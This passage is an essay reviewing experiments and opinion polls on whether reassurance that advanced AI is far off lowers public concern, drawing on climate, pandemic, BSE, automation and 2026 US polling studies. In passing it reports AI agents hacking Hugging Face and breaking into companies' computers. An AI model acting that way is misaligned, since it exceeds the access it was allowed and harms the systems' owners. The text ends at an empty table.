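Few of these climate experiments tested reassuring messages. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) did, using the real news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. Some campaigners argued that hopeful messages like this would motivate people better than gloomy ones. In a preliminary study of 574 people, motivation to reduce emissions was strongly linked to negative emotions and much more weakly linked to hope.

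The main experiment gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress on emissions. People who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to them, felt less distress and were less motivated than those who read the pessimistic one. Hope did not offset this by leading people to believe that their efforts would work.

All these differences are between the effects of good news and bad news. They do not establish that good news left people less motivated than hearing nothing would have, because most of the difference may have come from bad news raising motivation. Similarly, if one person says AGI is three years away and another replies that it is 30 years away, the reply may only cancel the effect of the warning, leaving people no calmer than they were before the exchange.

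A promised technical fix could reassure people in a similar way. Some engineers propose removing carbon dioxide from the air, and others propose cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. *A new hope or phantom menace* (Baum, 2025) suggests such proposals may give people reasons for hope, or at least help them avoid despair. Critics have long worried that the proposals would also weaken support for cutting emissions, a problem economists call moral hazard.

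In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues tested how reading about carbon removal affected 984 American adults' support for policies to cut emissions. Reading about it made climate change seem less threatening, and participants who felt less threatened supported these policies less. Reading about planting forests, which also removes carbon, did not have this effect. In some groups, reading about carbon removal also increased support in other ways, which offset part of the loss.

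Christine Merk and colleagues found the reverse in 2016, in an experiment with more than 650 participants. People who had learned about spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere spent more on offsetting carbon emissions than those who had not, apparently because the idea alarmed them. So a fix weakens support for prevention only if it sounds safe, and a drastic enough one can act as a warning.

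### Official reassurance about disease

Public health offers examples of reassurance outside the laboratory, where people faced real risks. In early 2020, several governments played down the new coronavirus. President Trump said on 22 January that the United States had it "totally under control". In March he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid causing panic.

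The effect of such statements is hard to measure because nearly everyone heard them along with a great deal of other news. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing two evening programmes, both on Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February, whereas Sean Hannity dismissed the danger until late that month and then gradually changed his position. In a survey of older Fox viewers, Hannity's audience reported changing their habits later than other viewers did, and Carlson's audience earlier. Places where more people watched Hannity than Carlson also had more cases and deaths in the first weeks of the pandemic.

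The two audiences may have differed in other ways, so Bursztyn and colleagues used local differences in when people tend to watch television. These differences affect how many people see each programme for reasons unrelated to their views on disease. The result held. This is probably the best evidence that reassurance can delay action in ordinary life, but it does not show how reassurance has this effect. Hannity's viewers may have felt less afraid, thought the virus less dangerous, or not heard what precautions to take.

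The effect on trust may appear only years later. After cattle in Britain began to die of BSE, or mad cow disease, ministers insisted that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The public felt betrayed and had less confidence in what the government said about risk. In 2000 a public inquiry reported that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

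The inquiry's conclusion about trust was a judgement rather than an experimental result, and other failures over BSE also angered people. It is still a useful warning because the people giving the reassurance were sincere, and most scientific opinion supported them for much of that time. They had presented a low probability of harm as safety, much as someone might present a median forecast of 2060 as a guarantee that nothing will happen before then.

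### Applying these results to AI

Most of the climate experiments tried to make a danger seem closer, whereas telling people there is plenty of time makes it seem further away. The two may not have equal and opposite effects. Belief in climate change averaged about 86 out of 100 among the participants in 63 countries, so an experiment could lower it much more than raise it. Someone who has never thought about when superintelligence might arrive could change their view a lot in either direction after hearing a single date.

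The delays in these studies are also much shorter than those in reassurances about AI. In Chandran and Menon's experiment, a year's delay left the same student facing the same disease. A fifty-year delay would move the danger from a 60-year-old to her grandchildren, so a reassurance about AI's timing often implies different victims as well as a later date. Older listeners may hear it less as a delay than as news that the danger is somebody else's. An experiment could test this by giving people different arrival dates for AI and comparing how young and old participants respond.

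Good news about emissions is more like good news about AI safety research than like a claim that the danger is far off. It is therefore closer to Narayanan's remark that the world is "on track" to prepare for catastrophic AI risks than to Ng's comparison to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hornsey and Fielding's result gives some reason to expect that an "on track" remark, even if true, would leave people less distressed and less motivated than a gloomy one. A company's report of real progress on safety would have the same effect, although hiding the progress would be dishonest.

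The evidence on how reassurance changes behavior is the hardest to apply to AI. Fox viewers who stopped worrying about the virus could skip washing their hands or go ahead with a trip, but a person who stops worrying about AI has few precautions to abandon. Reassurance about AI would more plausibly affect what voters ask for, which careers researchers choose and where donors send their money. A study that measures only fear in the minutes after a message would miss these effects.

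Trust may also break down differently with AI than it did with beef. British ministers largely agreed about beef, so the 1996 announcement discredited the government as a whole. Scientists and executives disagree in public about when advanced AI will arrive. If it arrived early, those who had said there was plenty of time would be embarrassed, and those who had given short timelines would seem more reliable. The loss of trust would matter more for an official who had repeated the reassurance, because the public might need to follow that official's instructions in the emergency.

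## Experiments that change what people hear about AI and its arrival

Some experiments have tested reactions to AI itself, so we don't have to reason from climate change or mad cow disease. One of them varied the date on which advanced AI would arrive. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text about "transformative AI", which experts predicted could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the year of arrival as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

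Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income, money for retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three groups read forecasts of when the technology would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than a group that read no forecast, but they did not support the policies any more strongly.

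UC Merced's news article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result or with the abstract. The abstract is safer to rely on because the researchers wrote it themselves.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

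A null result only excludes effects larger than the margin of error. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a simple comparison of two group averages, the 95% margin of error in standard deviations is then

1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.11.

So if the 2026 and 2060 groups reported almost the same worry, the true difference is probably no more than about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction. If about half of each group was worried, that is five to six percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected an effect if the date stopped one reader in ten from worrying, but it could easily have missed an effect on three in a hundred.

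In the large replication of the construal level experiments, imagining next year instead of tomorrow changed how abstractly people thought by only 0.08 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang could not have reliably detected an effect that small on worry, but they would almost certainly have detected one as large as in the heart disease study, where anxiety differed by one point on a 7-point scale between "tomorrow" and "a year from now".

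A more serious limit is that the dates hardly changed what people expected. Some participants predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but UC Merced reports no meaningful change in their views on when job losses would occur. Menon and Zhang called such beliefs "stubborn". If people don't accept a date, the experiment can't show how accepting it would make them feel.

Suppose that reading 2060 instead of 2030 moved the average reader's own estimate by three years, a tenth of the 30-year gap. An effect on worry of up to 0.11 standard deviations might have gone undetected. If worry changes in proportion to the change in the expected date, someone whose estimate moved by the full 30 years could worry less by as much as 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect.

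The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading one paragraph with a date in it does little to change worry, but weak evidence about people who have believed for years that AI is far off, such as Tristan Harris around 2015.

### Why the most distant date raised worry

Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more believable. In March 2024, a reader could easily dismiss the idea that AI would be able to replace teachers and nurses by 2026, less than two years later. Someone who gives the 2026 forecast a 5% chance and the 2060 forecast a 50% chance might well worry more about the second. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and they list the credibility of expert forecasts among the things their design left out.

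There may also have been nothing special about 2060. A statistically significant result and a nonsignificant one can be almost the same size. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the other two by 0.08 and 0.07, each with a margin of error of 0.11. Only the 2060 result would be significant, although all three texts had similar effects. This would fit the abstract, in which the forecasts together raised concern and the dates mattered little.

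On either account, the distant date left people no calmer than if they had heard nothing. This makes sense, because telling people that AI will take jobs in 2060 also tells them that AI will take jobs. Reassurances about timing have the same problem. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence and hears LeCun say that it is decades away also learns that a famous scientist expects it. A reassurance can only calm people who were already worried or who have just heard a warning.

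The texts also gave 2060 as the date of a disruption without saying there was plenty of time, so readers had to decide for themselves whether that was soon. Listeners who hear a trusted speaker say there is plenty of time may accept it without thinking about the date.

The effect of a date should also depend on what people expected before they read it. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports that in a 2018 survey by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, the median American gave a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist within ten years. Someone who already expects it by 2028 has no reason to be alarmed by a forecast of 2030, and would see 2060 as a long delay. If many of the 2024 participants thought this way, the 2060 text should have reassured them, but there is no sign that it did.

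Zhang and Dafoe also asked people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, specifying a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. The answers did not differ significantly, though agreement rose slightly as the period got longer. This puzzled the researchers, since machines should be able to do more jobs in 50 years than in 10. They suggested that people expect a disruptive decade, after which institutions adapt. Anyone who thinks so already believes that time helps with the problem, even if no one has reassured them.

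All these results concern work, and timing matters differently for job loss than for extinction. A 50-year-old who reads about 2060 will be 86 by then and has little reason to fear for her own job. Governments can also help unemployed people after layoffs begin, so waiting is more reasonable for unemployment than for a disaster that nobody survives. A date could affect fear of extinction more or less than it affects worry about jobs, and we can't tell which from Menon and Zhang's data.

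### Warnings and reassurances about automation

Zhang had already run three experiments, published in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*. They tested whether people who learned that automation threatened jobs would stop blaming trade and immigration, or would ask the government to prepare workers. In all three, people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Support for policies to prepare workers did not rise either, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

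In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) note in a review of earlier work that the information changed participants' factual beliefs about the risk of automation. Their demand for policy did not change, so someone who measured only demand would have concluded that the warning had no effect.

Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by contrast, found that telling American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation changed the taxes and government handouts they preferred. Personal relevance doesn't explain the difference from Zhang's results, because some of her participants also received information about their own jobs. The experiments also asked about different policies, and people may find it easier to connect a lost job with a government payment than with trade.

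An experiment in the United States and Germany by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) comes closest to testing reassurance. Most respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The researchers gave some respondents scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labour market, and those respondents became less concerned.

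This shows that a message can calm people about a technology, at least for the length of a survey. But the message was about how much harm automation would do, while a timing reassurance changes only when the harm is expected. The message also raised demand for government action among some people and lowered it among others, depending on what they had already believed about the future of work.

### Optimistic and pessimistic politicians

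*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and others read no message. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, they predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, they called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

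Of the people who read no statement, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The statements changed the answers by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
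| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Hornsey and Fielding compared good and bad news about carbon emissions, but could not tell whether good news lowers motivation or bad news raises it. Battiston and colleagues included a group that read nothing, so they could measure each effect separately. The optimistic statement reduced demand for government action, but by less than half as much as the pessimistic one increased it. This could mean that reassurance is weaker than alarm, that people had already heard plenty of optimism about AI, or that the invented optimist was less convincing.

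More surprisingly, the balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign any petition. They may have concluded that the matter was too uncertain to take a side, which would be a different kind of calming effect from a change in worry. Willingness to sign also overstates commitment, since only about 3% of the sample actually signed a petition on the website.

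The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among participants who had been pessimistic about AI and work before they read it, a difference the average effect does not show. A reassurance about timing would probably also have most effect on people who are already worried. If few people in a sample worry much, even a reassurance that calmed all of those who do would change the average very little.

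About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about. The effect of one reassuring statement may fade as quickly as these effects did, and if Harris is right that reassurance keeps people calm, it probably works through repetition.

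### People who use AI find it less threatening

In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues changed what people did with AI rather than what they read about it. They recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

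People in the ChatGPT group spent half an hour editing emails and were told nothing about the danger of AI or when it might come. The exercise made them between 7 and 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and more likely to think that they and society would benefit. It did not change how afraid they were of losing their jobs to technology.

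The affect heuristic predicts this, since people who like a technology tend to judge it safer. Participants could also have reached the same answer by reasoning. Someone who has just watched ChatGPT help with an email may conclude that such a system is nowhere near able to threaten humanity. That was a fair judgement of ChatGPT in 2023, but not of its successors. If participants reasoned this way, they used the experience to reassure themselves that dangerous AI was far off. The survey did not ask when they expected dangerous AI to exist, so its results can't show whether they gave their answers because they liked ChatGPT or because they expected a longer timeline.

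All the participants had opened ChatGPT accounts within months of its release, so they were not typical of the public. Most were still beginners. Only 30% used it at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. The researchers also measured attitudes just after the tasks, when the tool's usefulness was fresh in people's minds. More than a billion people now use AI, so even a small lasting effect of this kind could matter more to public concern than anything LeCun or Ng has said. But many of those users have also read about agents breaking into other companies' computers, which the participants editing emails in 2023 had not.

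ChatGPT users also became more supportive of government retraining and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers think these users expected to benefit personally but saw that other people might not. If so, people who feel safe themselves do not always ask less of the government.

### Headlines about extinction

Most of the experiments so far were about work. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested messages about extinction. In three experiments with headlines, run between February and June 2024, they tested whether stories of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, as some critics of AI companies argue. Each participant read five headlines about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the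 New York Times so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not in tone.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. These are small changes in what people think AI can do, rather than in how much they fear it.

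The evidence that catastrophe stories don't distract people from AI's present harms is reasonably good but not fully consistent. In the first experiment, reading the stories slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, as critics had feared, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

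People who read no headlines gave answers that bear more directly on Harris's complaint. They reasonably thought catastrophe was less likely than present harms. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant the impact would be if each outcome occurred, participants rated existential risks about the same as present harms and benefits. This looks like scope insensitivity, though the scale stops at 10, so anyone who gave misinformation a 9 could rate extinction at most one point higher.

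The question about likelihood also covered only the next ten years, so a participant who was sure that AI would kill everyone in 2050 should have given catastrophe a very low score. Some of the apparent scepticism may therefore be a belief that the danger is further off, and the experiments could not distinguish the two. Asking the same question about the next 10, 30 and 100 years would be an easy way to find out how much of the public's doubt is about timing.

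News coverage outside the laboratory also seems to have small effects. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very rare through the famous open letters and the first international AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of concern, because a person frightened by a headline may see no reason to look anything up.

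### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal message may do more than a headline. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people estimated, both before and after the event, the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

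The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that rise mostly reflects the survey's design. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to the next range, 60–80%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their answers most. Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. The experts may have been better able to appreciate reassuring arguments, such as Kestin's suggestion that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. That would be a small example of reassurance having an effect, but two people are too few to show it.

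The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by an optimist. Attendees had chosen an event with an alarming title, and half of them already put the danger at about 50%. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves, and Soares wants people to take the danger more seriously. The survey also did not ask how people felt.

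### A direct test of reassurance

No published experiment appears to have told people that there is plenty of time before advanced AI arrives and then measured whether they worried less about extinction. One could do so with five groups, each of which reads a different text of the same length:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An article about AI that does not mention danger |
| Warning | A scientist explains how advanced AI could kill everyone |
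| Warning and date | The same warning, with a forecast that such AI is about 40 years away |
| Warning and comfort | The same warning, with a statement that there is plenty of time to deal with it |
| Warning, date and comfort | The warning, the forecast and the statement |

If the warning alone does not frighten people more than the neutral article does, there is no fear for a reassurance to remove, and the experiment needs a better warning. If the warning does frighten them more, adding the date shows how a distant forecast alone affects that fear, and adding the comforting statement shows whether people need to be told the conclusion or draw it from the date themselves. Comparing the full reassurance with the neutral article would show whether people end up calmer than if they had never heard about the subject.

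The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people.

For a difference of 0.1, this comes to 1,568 people in each group, or 7,840 in total. For a difference of 0.05, the total is more than 31,000. The researchers should decide before they start how small an effect would still matter, so that a null result can count as evidence that reassurance has no important effect.

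Participants should rate their own fear separately from their estimate of the danger. They should also say when they expect such AI to exist, since Menon and Zhang's results are hard to interpret without knowing what date participants accepted. Asking about worry and expected dates some weeks before the experiment, among questions on other subjects, would help identify people whose concern is high enough to fall. A real choice, such as whether to give part of their payment to a safety charity, would be better evidence of how much priority participants give the issue than another rating.

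The texts can quote people who hold these views, so researchers would not have to invent forecasts. Brooks and LeCun have made many reassuring statements, and other scientists have issued warnings. Researchers should still tell participants afterwards that experts disagree, because some participants will have read only one side.

A second survey two months later would show whether any calm had lasted. In the three-country study, only about a quarter of the participants came back. At that rate, about 400 people would remain in each group, and the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so they would need to recruit more people or pay participants to return. They could also send each group a short message every week between the surveys, which would be closer to how people hear reassurance in ordinary life.

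## Opinion polls on belief, worry and priority

Polls can add to experiments that test messages on a few thousand volunteers by showing how a whole country responded to events. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic staff warned of human extinction in September. In polls taken in the weeks after those warnings, most Americans said that the danger was real and that it worried them, but hardly any named AI as the issue that would decide their vote.

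### How many people believe in the danger

Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. The answers varied less by party than most political opinions do. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters chose "almost certain". They differed mainly over "significant", which 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose.

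One American adult in six is almost sure that AI will destroy humanity, if their answers are taken literally. But the options were words without numbers, so "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. The question also gave no date, so someone who expects this to happen in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2500 could both answer "almost certain". We therefore can't tell how many of the people who believe it will happen think there is plenty of time.

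Estimates of belief also differ widely between polls. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 53% of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in seven months, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions and the samples.

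Far fewer people think of AI without a prompt. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of such dangers, asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had only 300 participants, so the last figure has a margin of error of about five points, but the overall rise is too large to be due to chance. The organisation calls its method rough because some participants did not take the questions seriously.

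Three-quarters of the people in the latest survey did not include AI when they could give up to three causes of extinction. Some may have known the argument but thought other causes were more likely. Many others, though, seem not to think of extinction by AI until a pollster mentions it, even if they then agree with the idea.

### How worried people say they are

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

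The words "could potentially" make it easy to express some concern, since even a sceptic may accept that a disaster is possible. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people may report how worried they are, taking into account how unlikely they think a disaster is. Others may report how bad it would be if it happened, and on that reading it is surprising that only 38% were very concerned.

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Harris's talk was about the second danger, so a person who is anxious about AI may still feel little about the scenario he described.

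Few pollsters ask about feelings directly. YouGov (2026) did, asking 1,099 adult citizens to choose from a list all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These are mild words, and a person can be cautious about AI without feeling much at all. The survey ended on 2 April, before the disclosures about OpenAI's agents.

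In 2023 YouGov found that about 70% of Americans, among both users and non-users of AI tools, were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. If the two pollsters' questions are roughly equivalent, Americans in September 2026 were about as worried about AI as they had been about nuclear weapons three years earlier. Slovic's ratings of hazards would predict this. But most people who say they are concerned about nuclear weapons also go about their lives as usual, so the comparison shows only that people worry about AI no less than about another danger of the same size.

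Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times version, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). He explained his calm by his lack of control and did not mention when the danger might arrive. People who feel powerless may stop thinking about a danger even if they expect it soon.

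### Where AI ranks among other issues

The New York Times and Siena interviewed 1,503 likely voters by telephone between 8 and 13 September, according to FOX 5 New York's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026). Only 11 of them (0.7%) named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, Nate Cohn of the Times wrote in an article that El País published in Spanish as *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is unlikely to be much above 1%.

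The pollsters finished writing their questions before the Anthropic warnings became a political subject, and they asked nothing about AI safety, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Cohn thought opinion had probably moved since the interviews. He also pointed out that "most important" is a demanding test, and that AI ranks alongside education and gun policy on it.

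The figure for AI is much higher when voters rate issues one at a time. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters about 16 issues this way, and 44% said that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, 73% for the future of democracy and 68% for healthcare. AI ranked 11th, just below abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and just above climate and the environment (41%). Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research found AI ahead of abortion, guns and climate. The gaps between these issues in Pew's poll are small enough that either order is plausible.

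But respondents could call as many issues "very important" as they liked. Pew's percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI's percentage was slightly below the average of 51%.

The best evidence about the gap between belief and priority comes from *The Argument*, which asked the same people about both. It found that 27% thought extinction by AI likely, 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

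| | Listed AI as a top-two issue | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not think it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity (2 out of 27) ranked it as a high priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both rates uncertain, but the difference appears small. Most of those who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction, and were presumably thinking of its effects on jobs, electricity prices or children.

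In its headline, *The Argument* claimed that voters think AI could end humanity but don't care. This overstates the result, because a voter who cannot afford her rent may put the cost of living and healthcare first and still be frightened of AI. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger will stay theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion may then change quickly.

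Voters may also leave AI out when asked what will decide their vote because the parties don't offer them a clear choice on it. The Times and Siena found that 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, which leaves 18% with no preference, compared with only 3% on immigration. Someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger in the world but sees no difference between the candidates on it has no reason to say it will decide her vote. Questions about voting therefore measure something narrower than how much an issue matters to people.

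National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes a poll in which the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, avoided this problem by asking what the next Congress should do. About four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority. About eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs, and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. About as many voters prioritised investigating the Trump administration as regulating AI, and fewer prioritised ending military aid to Israel. Four in ten is a considerable number for a subject that Congress had done little about.

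SmarterArticles offers a weaker argument that AI is a low priority for the public. It points to a March 2026 Gallup survey that asked Americans how much they worried about 16 domestic problems, which did not include AI. That omission reflects Gallup's choice of questions, so the survey can't show how much people worried about AI.

The election in November fits the polls. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). Transformer also reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly. Those results may reflect the candidates the groups chose as much as voters' views on AI.

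Where AI did affect local politics, the cause was usually data centres. The Times and Siena found that 61% of voters opposed building them. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) lists the reasons people gave. Water and the environment came first at 32%, followed by the effect on local communities and resources at 21%, while 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI. Infobae reports that Democrats and Republicans have joined forces against data centres in dozens of states and towns. People can therefore act against AI when they can see a building, know who approved it and have some hope of stopping it.

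### Support for rules, and how the question changes the answer

Polls find that most Americans want government safeguards on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. The Associated Press and NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, based on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September.

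In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten people supported human control of AI, but in another poll only four in ten said AI laws should be a high priority for Congress. Much of the gap is probably because people answering the second question had to weigh AI against other issues. The polls also differ in other ways. People may want human control without thinking new laws would achieve it, and one poll covered all adults while the other covered only registered voters.

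Support for stopping AI development depends even more on wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until companies prove their systems safe. The polls of September 2026 came after much more alarming news, but most of them found less support for stopping:

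| Poll | What people agreed to or chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI is "good enough" and development should pause | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |

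Politico offered the alternative of continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and 31% chose it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down. Many people who would accept a pause if a pollster proposed it evidently prefer something milder when it is offered. Because of this framing effect, a single percentage for "support for a pause" is not very informative.

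Some of the agreement also comes from agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement, or call it likely, regardless of its content. The October 2025 YouGov survey probably contains an example. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. According to SmarterArticles, 63% of the same sample thought AI was at least somewhat likely to advance beyond human control. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both statements likely.

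A person with a settled view of where AI is heading would probably not agree with both statements. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, though, because people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, such as a virus, and "somewhat likely" is vague.

Opinions about which party to trust look equally unsettled. When the Times and Siena asked which party would handle AI better, 82% picked one. When the Associated Press and NORC let people say they trusted neither party or both equally, about four in ten chose neither and nearly two in ten chose both, so only about four in ten picked a party. Many of the 82% presumably named a party because the question seemed to require it.

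A short text can change such opinions, perhaps even if its argument is weak. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants read brief arguments that AI is dangerous. Every argument, including one used only as a control, received an average rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger. This is a reason to doubt that warnings from prominent scientists persuade the public by themselves, although a scientist on the evening news may be more persuasive than a paragraph about experts.

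Politico's respondents disagreed about whether AI leaders' warnings were sincere. About half thought that leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

### What changed between 2021 and autumn 2026

Only repeated questions can show whether opinion has moved, and Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable surveys about AI are rare. One of the longest is in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The shares who were more concerned were:

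| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
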